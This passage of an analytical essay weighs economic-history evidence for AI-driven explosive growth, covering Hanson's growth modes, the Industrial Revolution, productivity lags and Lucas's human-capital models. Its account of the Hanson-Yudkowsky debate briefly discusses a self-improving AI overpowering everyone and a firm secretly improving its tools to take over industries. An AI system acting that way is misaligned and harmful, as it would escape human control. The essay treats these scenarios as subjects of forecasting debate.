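The average growth rate for hunting is fairly secure. An increase from 10,000 people to 4 million over two million years is between eight and nine doublings, whatever happened along the way. But with two data points before 10,000 BC, nobody can tell whether growth was steady or came in short bursts between long periods of stagnation. The number of modes is also uncertain. An earlier draft of Hanson's paper, quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, fits another of De Long's series with two modes before farming, whose doubling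 times were 1.37 million and 130,000 years.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that hardly anyone, Hanson included, had systematically measured how well these models fit. Hanson compared average errors, but a model with eight adjustable numbers should fit the data more closely than a hyperbola with two or three. He also chose three modes after seeing where the growth rate had changed. This is a reasonable way to describe history, but the regularities in the result are weaker evidence than they would be if he had predicted them.

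The biggest weakness is that there are only two transitions between economies, or three if the growth of brains counts as the same kind of thing as the growth of output. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz suspected that people call the two transitions "phase shifts" to persuade themselves that some law produces them. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. Hanson similarly argues in *The Great Cycle Rule* that people can't be very sure of patterns on this scale but would be crazy to ignore them. Cold Takes accepts his extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for the modes to follow a pattern.

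Erdil's point is a reason to take another speed-up seriously, but not to expect a doubling time of two weeks. That forecast requires the size of the jumps to be a stable feature of history, and an explanation of the jumps might give a reason to think it is. Hanson suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why faster growth had to wait, but not why it should then be about a hundred times faster. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, adds that an explanation must account for all the other times when no such change happened.

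### The case for machine intelligence as the cause

The output series provides no evidence that AI in particular would cause the next speedup in growth. Hanson argues for AI separately in IEEE Spectrum, based on what a technology would have to do to speed up the whole economy. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a few percent of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them would not be enough. Advanced nanotechnology would mainly make equipment cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. By contrast, about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages for human labour, and every industry needs workers.

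Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing such a jump. Hanson argues that this is because they took over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable. He compares tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. If many tasks need about the same level of ability, they form a wide plateau, and a small further rise floods all of them at once. He thought this most likely if the first capable machines were emulations of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most tasks.

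Growth would then accelerate for three reasons. Manufacturing machine workers quickly could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of workers would also fall as fast as the cost of computing, which had been falling much faster than the economy grew. And a larger market for computers would pay for faster improvements in them. As in Hanson's 1998 model of machine labour, none of this requires machines smarter than people.

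The need for such a broad technology comes from another of his essays, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). He argued that cheap computing alone would not produce explosive growth, because production also needs trained people, land, energy, legal approval and much else, and whatever improves slowest holds back the rest. He doubted that any single technology could overcome this quickly, and guessed that all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half. Four days later, when he announced the growth-mode work, he suggested a faster mode within about 50 years. He used a model of saving and investment in the essay and extrapolated from history in the announcement, so his estimate depended heavily on the method.

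Not all economists accept that machine labour would have so large an effect. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* quotes Bryan Caplan, who called the idea "the single craziest claim" in Hanson's later book on brain emulations and found the arguments for it very weak.

Bostrom uses the growth modes at the start of *Superintelligence* to make two arguments. The first, more modest one is that growth rates have risen enormously before, so another large rise is plausible and a forecast of rapid growth from AI is less strange than it sounds. The second is that if the economy is going to grow as fast as Hanson's figures imply, machine intelligence is probably involved, because it is hard to imagine people keeping up with such a pace. The first argument needs only the fact that growth has sped up, but the second depends on the extrapolated doubling time, which is the least certain part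 of Hanson's work.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overpower everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-written AI suddenly going from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10 percent.

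Hanson wrote that tools often help to improve other tools, but that no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed world growth rates. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought it fell short because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. He also noted that the winners in farming and industry gained less of an advantage over their rivals than the first successful form of life, which seems to have eliminated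 all others. He thought the main reason was that information now leaks more easily from leaders to rivals.

Yudkowsky replied that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. The outside view works better for familiar projects. He thought neither method works for something really new, and that the best anyone can do is reason about causes and draw loose conclusions, which he called the "weak inside view". For example, an observer of the universe's first nine billion years could not have predicted the first self-copying molecule by extrapolating any trend. Yudkowsky argued that human minds had produced all of Hanson's economic data, and that a new kind of mind would change that cause.

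Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of exponentials did not continue. Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. He had also listed, as one of their points of agreement, that long-term trends are "suggestive of future events, but not strongly so".

Their disagreement was therefore mainly about what to use instead of the growth modes, and less about how far to trust them. Hanson relied on tested economic concepts and suspected that people who call their own case exceptional are making excuses, as they had about the dotcom economy. Yudkowsky called the quarrel over which comparison to use "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. A commenter on that post proposed describing the past events without labels such as "singularity" and then asking how much they imply about AI. Described that way, the spread of agriculture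 seemed to imply very little about a machine that improves its own design.

That test is a good one, and it weakens Hanson's two-week figure more than his doubts about a sudden takeover. Those doubts rest largely on how innovations accumulate and spread, and Engelbart's project resembles self-improving AI more than farming does. But Engelbart's team relied on people for all of its research, a limit that AI might remove. Yudkowsky's reasoning also has a gap, because it implies that progress should speed up but not by how much. He said he could not predict that a doubling time would be cut in half.

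Hanson and Yudkowsky were also partly talking about different quantities. Hanson wrote that the next transition would change the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly", while Yudkowsky was concerned with the capability of a single AI.

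## The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Bostrom's first argument is that growth has jumped before and so could jump again. This requires only one well-documented jump, not a regular pattern of jumps or a doubling time of two weeks. The Industrial Revolution is the usual example because it is recent enough for economists to have fairly good figures.

The argument from precedent starts from how unlikely the Industrial Revolution would have looked beforehand. Over the four centuries to 1652, British income per head grew by less than a tenth of a percent a year. Someone who knew this could have objected to a forecast of growth more than ten times as fast because such growth had never lasted, yet the forecast would have been right. People make the same objection today. According to Vox's *How AI could explode the economy*, no country has ever sustained growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, not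 even England during the Industrial Revolution, Japan in the 1960s or China in recent decades. If the argument from precedent works, the lack of a past example is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts but not to rule them out.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also base the size of the next jump in growth on the Industrial Revolution. They ask whether AI that can broadly replace human labour could speed up world growth about tenfold, as industrialization did. After reviewing nine objections, they find this plausible but don't think anyone should be confident of it.

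In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), they warned that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The signatories did not claim to know that this would happen, and Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher who helped organize the statement, compared the situation to driving in fog.

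The Industrial Revolution is a good answer to people who dismiss the idea of a large rise in growth, but it doesn't show how likely one is. It could be used to defend a forecast of 300 percent growth as well as one of 30 percent. Many other inventions also didn't have this effect. Water mills, the horse collar and the printing press each changed an industry, but progress then slowed again. A forecaster who wants to show more than a bare possibility has to look at how large the rise in growth was, what caused it and how long it took.

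### How large the rise was

Economic historians now think the Industrial Revolution was slower than its name suggests. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* estimates that British income per head grew 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. At those rates, income slightly more than doubled in each period, though the first lasted 614 years and the second only 170. But the growth rate rose less than fourfold, and 0.48 percent is slow by modern standards.

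Productivity also grew slowly in the early factory age. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, and that growth reached about 0.8 percent a year only by 1860 (reported in ITIF 2020). In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr describes a growing but not universal consensus that the early stages were slower than people had supposed.

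Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, makes the change sound much more abrupt, with the growth of efficiency (output from a given quantity of all inputs) rising from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year within about 50 years of 1800. In a later chapter, Clark (2024) dates the arrival of modern rates to 1860. Crafts also places the faster growth well after the first factories, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Fifty years is very short compared with the history of farming but longer than most people's working lives.

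European incomes sometimes grew before the Industrial Revolution. In *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) assembled annual figures for income per head in six European countries. They confirm that sustained growth is recent, but reject the idea that living standards had never risen over the long run before it. Earlier growth tended to last a few decades before giving way to stagnation or decline. Broadberry attributes Britain's lead mainly to its economy shrinking less often, rather than to especially fast growth.

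Whether the Industrial Revolution broke with past growth depends on the curve it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* plots world output against its doubling time, both on logarithmic scales, and finds the event almost perfectly on trend, though it calls its own analysis very crude. Roodman, using a more careful model, found nineteenth-century growth surprisingly high. If the crude graph is right, the Industrial Revolution is further evidence for a hyperbolic curve, but it does not show that growth can rise without warning.

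### Clancy's test

The economist Matt Clancy had debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*. In July 2026, he worked out what growth rate a literal comparison with the Industrial Revolution would imply. British income per head grew 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, nearly 15 times as fast. If growth in an economy that now grows 2 percent a year sped up by the same factor, it would reach 29 percent a year, close to Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

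This result depends heavily on the earlier growth rate, which is very small and hard to measure. The table uses three possible values for that rate and compares multiplying today's growth rate by the historical ratio with adding the historical increase in percentage points.

| Growth before industry (% a year) | Ratio to 1.02% | 2% growth multiplied by the ratio | 2% growth plus the same points |
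|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 34 | 68% | 3.0% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 29% | 3.0% |
| 0.13 | 8 | 16% | 2.9% |

An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the estimate of medieval growth greatly changes a forecast that multiplies the growth rate, but barely changes one that adds to it. If growth before industrialization had been exactly zero, the ratio would be infinite. The best-supported historical finding is therefore that British growth rose by about one percentage point.

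Clancy's own objection is that growth varied widely from year to year. When growth averages 0.07 percent, ten times the average is only 0.7 percent. Years that good were common in an economy where a good harvest, or the recovery from a bad one, could raise income by several percent. For example, if annual growth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points, about 45 percent of years would have exceeded 0.7 percent. In a rich country today, ten times the average would be about 20 percent, which hardly ever happens.

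People before 1652 had seen growth of 1 percent many times, but not for decades without a collapse. This fits Broadberry's finding that having fewer bad years mattered more than growing faster in good ones. Growth of 20 percent, if forecast today, would be much further from experience, since rich countries have not had even one such year.

To allow for this, Clancy measured the rise in standard deviations of annual growth. The calculation amounts to

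$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{now}} + \frac{1.02 - 0.07}{\sigma_{\text{then}}} \times \sigma_{\text{now}}$$

where $g_{\text{now}}$ is today's average growth rate, and $\sigma_{\text{then}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{now}}$ are the standard deviations of annual growth before industry and today. The fraction gives the size of the Industrial Revolution relative to the ordinary ups and downs of its time. Multiplying by today's standard deviation converts it into percentage points for a modern economy. The answer is growth of about 2.8 percent a year. At the long-run American rate of 1.7 percent, income per head doubles in about 41 years. At 2.8 percent it would double in 25, which would make people much richer over a lifetime but is nowhere near explosive.

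The method assumes that annual swings are a sensible unit for measuring changes in long-run average growth. A believer in explosive growth can reasonably doubt this, because harvests, epidemics and wars caused most of the swings before 1652, while the average depended on technology and population. If a bad harvest cuts income by 5 percent and the next year's crop restores it, annual growth swings widely but the fifty-year average hardly changes. Someone in 1652 who looked only at fifty-year averages would have found a lasting rate of 1 percent far more surprising than someone who looked at single years would have.

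Using longer averages does not necessarily support the larger forecast, however. If each year's growth were independent of the last, averaging would shrink both standard deviations in the same proportion, and the answer would still be 2.8 percent. The answer would change only if old economies recovered from bad years more reliably than modern ones do. That may be true, since a harvest failure need not reduce the next year's crop, but it would have to be measured.

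A believer can also reply that growth forecasts from AI don't depend on this comparison. Cold Takes, which considers explosive growth possible, says the theoretical case would survive if past data didn't show acceleration, but concedes that the whole case would be somewhat weaker, which seems fair. Clancy's 2.8 percent shows that the Industrial Revolution supports a forecast of 30 percent only if one chooses to multiply, and that choice needs a reason, which a theory of why growth rose could provide. The figure is not an upper limit on what AI could do.

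### Escaping the limit of land

Economists disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Robert Lucas, for example, attributed it mainly to people's investment in their own skills. Another explanation, which leads to a direct comparison with AI, is that industry freed production from its dependence on land.

Kremer's equation for output, $Y = AP^{\alpha}$, in which land's share is $1 - \alpha$, shows why a fall in that share would matter. If the share is one-third, doubling the population at a given level of technology lowers output per person by 21 percent. If the share falls to one-twentieth, the same doubling lowers it by only 3 percent. More people, tools and workshops can then raise total output without being held back by land as they were before, even if technology improves no faster.

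In a 2025 paper, the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated a growth model for England that allows the importance of land to change over time. Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, as one would expect if productivity was not growing. From 1600 to 1800, productivity increased considerably as towns and small-scale industry expanded. Wages still stagnated between 1750 and 1800, while the population rose by about 45 percent. In medieval conditions, that population growth would have cut wages by more than a quarter, so keeping them level required a lot of progress. After 1800, wages grew more in 60 years than they had in the previous 200.

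Land rents are the main clue to what had changed. Population and capital both grew quickly from 1750, and each should have made land scarcer and raised its price. But rents stayed almost flat, which suggests that production came to need less land per unit of output.

Coal is the most likely reason that land stopped limiting Britain's growth. Before steam power, most energy came from firewood, fodder for horses and food for workers, all of which took up fields or forests. A coal mine takes up very little land, and a steam engine could turn its coal into motion. The timing also fits, since Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield explained much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. Imports may have helped to hold British rents down too, since the cotton and some of the grain that Britain used grew on land elsewhere. The whole world, however, could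 not escape the limit of its land by importing.

On this account, the Industrial Revolution could happen only once, because production that no longer depends much on land can gain little more from reducing that dependence. This gives some support to the view in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the event may have been a one-time phase transition. It also suggests that another transition could come from easing whichever input replaced land as the main limit on growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that this input is labour, since firms can build more machines and offices as the economy grows but can't build more workers.

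If AI could substitute for workers as coal substituted for woodland and pasture, the economy could grow without population growth. The information industry from about 1970 to 2022 roughly parallels industry in the two centuries before steam. It was innovative and grew quickly, but it needed skilled people for almost everything it did, just as early industry had needed land.

An important weakness of the comparison is that land had few uses, mainly growing food, fibre and fuel, while people do many different jobs. Replacing firewood with coal removed a large part of the demand for land at once. An AI system that wrote all the world's software would leave nursing, building work and many other jobs much as they were, and people might spend their extra income on those services.

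### What an escape from labour would look like in the data

For this to have happened, AI services, including those performed by robots, must make up most of what the economy produces, and supplying them must require very little human labour. The second condition covers the whole supply chain: software, chip design and manufacture, chipmaking equipment, data centres and electricity. Growth in AI revenue alone would not show that both conditions had been met. If AI firms double in size each year but need twice as many engineers and electricians to do it, their growth still depends on the supply of people.

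Suppose AI services accounted for 60 percent of all value produced and paid 5 percent of it to workers along the supply chain, while the rest of the economy still paid out 60 percent. Labour's share of national income would be 27 percent, less than half its present level of very roughly 60 percent. A fall that large would be hard to miss, and so far in the 2020s the share has not fallen by much.

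Statisticians could get an earlier warning by estimating how much labour the AI supply chain uses and whether that amount is falling relative to output. This requires only present-day data on each industry in the chain, not guesses about future AI. No thorough estimate seems to exist.

A falling labour share would not by itself be evidence of faster growth, because a few firms with little competition could keep more of their revenue as profit without making the economy grow any faster. The evidence for the Industrial Revolution is convincing because rents stayed flat while almost everything else rose. The corresponding pattern for AI would be flat wages while output and investment grow very quickly, which would be much worse for most people than flat rents were. Industrialization itself changed labour's share of national income little, according to Crafts in *Slow Real Wage Growth During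 the Industrial Revolution*.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates 12 indicators of explosive growth every month. As of 1 July 2026, it showed no decisive evidence of a transformation. This is only weak evidence about 2035, since a sector that doubles every year can be almost invisible in national statistics until a few years before it dominates them. But forecasts of an imminent escape from labour still rest on expectations about AI rather than economic data.

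### How long new technologies took to raise productivity

An economic change can be as large as the Industrial Revolution without being explosive. A tenfold rise in income per head requires growth of 1.5 percent a year if it takes 150 years, 4.7 percent if it takes 50, and 16.6 percent if it takes 15. The statement of July 2026 makes a claim about both size and speed, and the historical evidence weighs against the claim about speed.

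| Technology | A plausible starting point | Clear effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | after 1830 | about 60 years |
| Electricity | commercial lighting, 1879 | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers | first microprocessor, 1971 | late 1990s | about 25 years |

Crafts found that steam contributed less to growth, and later, than historians had believed. An IMF (2025) article gives two reasons. The industries that used steam were at first such a small part of the economy that even rapid progress in them barely affected the total. Businesses also had to reorganize to get the full benefit, and that took a long time.

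The electrification of factories is an example of such reorganization. In a 1990 paper on the dynamo, the economic historian Paul David described how factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The motor drove the same overhead shafts and belts, so the factory kept its layout and gained little. The big improvement came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, cheaper buildings. The San Francisco Fed (2026) dates this change to the 1920s, four decades after commercial electric lighting began and about eighty years after scientists had established the principles of electric power.

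Computers followed a similar course but had a shorter payoff. American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, just as computers were spreading through offices, which puzzled economists for years. Frey (2026) recounts in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that output per hour finally grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the boom faded. In a heading in his essay on AI, the economist Paul Krugman asks whether the payoff lasted only ten years.

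The computer boom also shows how a small industry can affect national efficiency growth. A sector's contribution is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own efficiency growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated that semiconductors made up only 0.9 percent of American business output between 1996 and 1999, but the industry's efficiency grew by 45 percent a year, so it added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in efficiency. Computer manufacturing added nearly 0.3 more. Together the two industries produced 2.5 percent of output but accounted for more than half of the total efficiency growth of 1.16 percent a year. Steam-powered industries were also small, but nothing in them improved that fast. AI could therefore show up in the national figures while it is still a small sector, if its efficiency rises fast enough.

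The delays in the table get shorter each time, but they depend partly on the choice of starting points, which makes it risky to extend the series to AI. Counting from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine, would make the first delay about 120 years. Counting from the early 1950s, when firms bought their first computers, would make the third about 45. AI's delay could be counted from ChatGPT in 2022 or, following the San Francisco Fed's timeline, from the emergence of data-driven machine learning in the 1990s. Counted from the 1990s, the delay before AI's productivity boom is already longer than the microprocessor's was.

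### A few years, or a smaller boom than the last one

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of the statement's organizers, doesn't expect AI to repeat these delays. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, he says that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, an AI company. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026) describes an internal company model in which, under certain conditions, American output is almost 50 percent larger by 2030.

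The delay may be shorter for AI. Electrification required new power lines, motors and buildings, while most firms can use an AI system through the computers and internet connections they already have. Suppliers can also deliver an improved model to all their customers at once, which was impossible with an improved steam engine. And if AI becomes capable enough, it could do some of the work of reorganizing businesses. But the first two advantages only speed up access to the technology, and slow access was only part of the earlier delay. Factory owners could get electric motors long before they knew how to arrange a factory around them.

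Carl Benedikt Frey thinks we would be lucky if AI matched even the brief computer boom. Computers mostly calculated and retrieved information, and users could rely on the results without checking the arithmetic. AI produces texts, programs and judgements that may be convincing but wrong. If someone is responsible for the outcome, an expert still has to check it. Frey calls this the verification tax. The real gain is the time saved in producing a draft minus the time spent checking it.

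If checking a piece of work takes a quarter of the time it used to take to do it, even an instant and free AI draft can at most quadruple an expert's output. If checking takes three-quarters of the time, output can rise by at most a third. Making the AI faster would not raise these limits, but making it more reliable would, because people could then check less.

Frey's evidence is mixed. In a large study of customer support, where the work was standardized and easy to evaluate, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, and novices gained most. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with access to AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025, however, so the trial is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. Frey also cites economy-wide figures for late 2025. Output per hour grew at an annual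 rate of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter, but a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effects of the business cycle grew only 0.2 percent over the year.

Frey's argument is strongest in fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes are serious and hard to see. It is weaker where a machine can check the work, as when software is tested automatically. The verification tax also depends on how much people trust AI systems, and they would presumably check less if the systems had a long record of being right. Building that record takes time, though, as does changing the rules on liability, insurance and professional standards. So Frey makes a good case for a delay but a less convincing one that the eventual gain will be small. AI might be able to do most work within Korinek's "few years", but firms could still take longer to let it do so.

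### Different readings of the same history

Korinek and Frey agree on most of the facts about steam, electricity and computers. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this is typical. They think people who disagree about whether AI will transform society are often disagreeing about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, and only partly about AI itself. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and say they differ on three questions: whether intelligence needs a biological basis, what period predictions should cover, and what path technology follows in the long run.

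Much of the dispute about the Industrial Revolution comes from the second and third questions. Industrialization looks like a sudden leap when viewed over ten thousand years, and another leap seems quite possible, but growth in the richest countries looks remarkably steady over the past 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who points out that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet profoundly changed how people live. Several of these technologies also automated parts of research, yet none of them seems to have altered the long-run growth rate of the American economy.

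A skeptic can take this as the best available guide to AI and expect AI to be one more great invention that keeps growth at about 2 percent. Ray Kurzweil's theory is consistent with much of the same history. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks that each new curve is steeper than the one before, so that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. A long series of new technologies has so far left the American growth rate where it was, which is evidence against the idea that this pattern will speed up the economy. People who expect AI to be different have to identify something the earlier inventions lacked, and they usually point to the ability to replace people in nearly all work instead of helping them with some of it.

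Fisher and Severini think this leaves the transformationalists with a heavy burden of argument, especially those who call the outcome inevitable. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal probably did free industry from the limit of land, and the doubling Adams observed was real, but he was wrong to treat the growth of one important input as a law for everything that depended on it.

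## Lucas's models of human capital and industrialisation

Coal helps explain how British production grew beyond the limit set by land, but not why incomes have kept rising in the two centuries since. Robert Lucas tried to explain this rise with human capital, which people can increase by spending time learning. His models may also apply to machine intelligence, because AI developers have to divide their computing power between using their systems and improving them.

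Lucas did not develop his models with AI in mind, and few people have applied them to it. The point about copyable skill comes from Sandberg's survey of singularity models. The comparisons of study time with training, family size with the number of copies of an AI system, and late-industrialising countries with AI are new extrapolations from Lucas's work, and no published research has tested them.

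### Growth from time spent learning

Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, treats human capital $h$ as a worker's general skill level. One worker with skill $h$ produces as much as two workers with half that skill. Each spends a share $u$ of their non-leisure time on production and the rest on learning, and skill grows as

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = d(1-u)h$$

where $d$ measures how effective learning is. The growth rate is $d(1-u)$ whatever the level of skill, so growth is exponential. Output is

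$$Y = A K^{\beta}(uhN)^{1-\beta}h_a^{\gamma}$$

where $K$ is capital, $N$ the number of workers and $h_a$ the average skill in the economy. Technology $A$ stays constant, so lasting growth in income per person has to come from skill. The last term is an external effect: skilled people make others more productive, but nobody takes this into account when deciding how long to study.

Lucas compared his models with the American economy between 1909 and 1957. Labour earned about 75 percent of income, income per person grew about 1.4 percent a year, and he put $\gamma$ at about 0.4. When capital and output grow at the same rate, these figures imply that skill grew by

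$$1.4\% \times \frac{0.75}{0.75+0.4} \approx 0.9\% \text{ a year}$$

The value of $d$ follows from the condition that studying and saving have equal returns. The return on capital was about 6.75 percent. The return on studying is $d$, plus about 0.5 percentage points because wages per unit of skill rise, and 1.3 points because the skill passes to a growing family. That makes $d$ about 0.05. For skill to grow 0.9 percent a year, people must spend 18 percent of their time learning, so $u$ is 0.82.

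At that rate, skill doubles in 77 years. If people spent 28 percent of their time learning instead, skill would grow 1.4 percent a year and double in 50 years. But working time would fall from 82 to 72 percent, which would immediately cut skill-weighted labour by 12 percent. Skill-weighted labour would take 26 years to catch up with the level it would have reached without the change, and after that the gain would keep growing.

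The extra study has what Lucas calls a growth effect, because it permanently changes the growth rate. A level effect raises output once, and growth then returns to its old rate. For example, removing an inefficiency that reduces output by 5 percent adds only half a percentage point a year to growth if the gain takes ten years to arrive. Much of what people expect from AI could be a level effect. A tool that made every worker 50 percent more productive over twenty years would add about two points a year to growth, but only during those years.

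Growth in the model also has an upper limit. If everyone studied all the time, skill would grow 5 percent a year and nobody would produce anything. An economy can grow faster if people study more, but its growth can't keep accelerating that way.

The calibration shows that the model can reproduce American growth, but not that skill caused that growth. Lucas admitted that nobody can directly measure a society's human capital, and he did not know whether other evidence supported his value for the external effect. The economist Paul Romer noted that human capital in this model grows without bound, so it seems to be something different from years of schooling.

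### Why the exponent matters

"Everything hinges on exactly how this is done," Lucas wrote about the link between study and skill. His equation has constant returns: a year of study adds the same percentage to skill however much people already know. To see what this assumption does, put a growth exponent $r$ on $h$:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = d(1-u)h^r$$

The table starts each curve at 1, growing 0.9 percent a year.

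| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.37 | 2.46 | 2.57 |
| 500 | 41 | 90 | 395 |
| 1,000 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 1,111 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

Growth continues forever at a steady rate only when the exponent is exactly 1. With $r = 0.9$, the growth rate halves in 1,111 years and eventually approaches zero, so Lucas concluded that human capital can't sustain growth indefinitely when the exponent is below 1.

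The case for constant returns is that each generation builds on the last. Lucas models a family that lives forever, so children don't have to start from nothing. But inheriting skill doesn't guarantee that each percentage gain will be as easy as the one before, and Charles Jones argues that ideas get harder to find.

A century of American data is hardly enough to settle this, because the curves in the table barely separate in that time. With AI, a small difference in the exponent could matter much sooner. If a system's capability initially grew at a continuous rate of 90 percent a year, a hundred times faster than skill in the example, the first row of the table would apply after one year and the last row after eleven.

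### Study time and training compute

For AI, $h$ could stand for the capability of a developer's systems, $u$ for the share of computing power that serves users, and $1-u$ for the share that goes into research and training. As with time spent studying, putting more computing power into training reduces output now and raises it later.

The main difference is that every person has to learn separately, while one training run can improve every copy of an AI system. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 18 for training. If its computing power grows to 200 units but it still uses 18 for training, the training share falls from 18 to 9 percent, yet the system could improve as quickly as before. In Lucas's equation, halving the share of time spent learning would halve the growth rate.

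Unlike the hours in a person's day, computing power can grow. If progress depends on the amount of compute used for training rather than the share, capability could accelerate as developers buy more chips, even if the share never changes. It could also slow down if each improvement takes more compute than the last. Lucas's equation leaves out both possibilities, so it can't provide a growth rate for AI without new measurements.

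Use and training also overlap. Lucas thought that learning by doing might be the most important way people acquire skill. An AI system that helps write its successor's software is likewise working and contributing to learning at the same time. If a developer counts this work as use, the training share would understate the computing power that went into improving the system.

### Fewer children with more schooling

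Lucas's account of the Industrial Revolution centres on the fall in births that slowed population growth. In *The Industrial Revolution: Past and Future*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Lucas (2004) argued that the modern age stood apart because better technology stopped leading to a larger population, and not only because of new technology.

Lucas's explanation uses the economist Gary Becker's idea of a trade-off between the quantity and "quality" of children, meaning the time and resources that parents give each child. In a traditional farming family, children could learn most of what they needed by working, so parents had little reason to pay for schooling. New technologies then raised the wages of people with the skills to use them. Some parents responded by having fewer children and educating them better. The more skilled workforce increased the return on skill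 further, which encouraged more parents to do the same.

Lucas recognised that the process could stall. "Someone has to dig potatoes, after all," he wrote, and he suspected that many early industrial revolutions had died out because demand for skilled work was too limited. England could avoid this by importing food and specialising in work that needed more skill.

*What Was the Industrial Revolution?* (Lucas 2018) models the cost of educating a family's children as the number of children multiplied by the schooling each receives. Having another child therefore makes it more expensive to give all of them an extra year at school. Parents choose education over a larger family when they care enough about their children's future and schooling improves the children's prospects enough.

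*The Global Industrial Revolution* (Lucas and Sáenz, 2025) extended this theory to families with two working parents. Luis Felipe Sáenz completed the paper after Lucas died. Their economy has a traditional technology that uses land and unskilled labour and a modern one whose output rises in proportion to skill. Only the traditional technology improves on its own. If it improves enough to outweigh the effect of dividing land among more people, parents can spare time to educate their children. Skill builds up over generations until the modern technology becomes profitable. If traditional productivity improves too little, population growth absorbs the gains and the economy stagnates again at a slightly higher income.

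Early industrial work favours physical strength, so fathers enter it first. Mothers withdraw from paid work to educate children and return when skill has become more valuable than strength. This produces a U-shaped pattern in women's employment. Lucas and Sáenz also found this pattern when they compared 140 countries in 1990 and in 2018.

They calibrated the model to Britain from 1400 to 2000. Since they chose its parameters to match income growth and the long-run level of women's employment, its success on those measures is weak evidence. It also reproduces the move out of farming and the fall in births, which is more encouraging. The international data, which start in 1900, fit the general story as well. In every group of countries whose population growth peaked within the data, the peak came at an income of between 2,000 and 3,000 dollars per person, in 2011 prices. But schooling and income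 rose together, so these comparisons can't show how much of the rise in income came from education.

The owner of an AI system faces a different trade-off. Parents pay for each child's schooling, so better schooling makes a large family more expensive, which led parents to have fewer children. AI developers face no close equivalent to this cost, because they can train a system once and then pay only to run each copy. The more copies they run, the less the training costs per copy. Some trade-off remains, because a more capable system may need more chips to run, leaving fewer for other copies.

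### Copyable skill

When a human expert dies or retires, someone else has to spend years acquiring the same skill. Lucas included this limit in a model where people learn by meeting others. Each worker meets other workers at a rate $a$ that depends on schooling, and adopts the skill of anyone more productive. New workers start with no knowledge, so older workers have to teach them before retiring.

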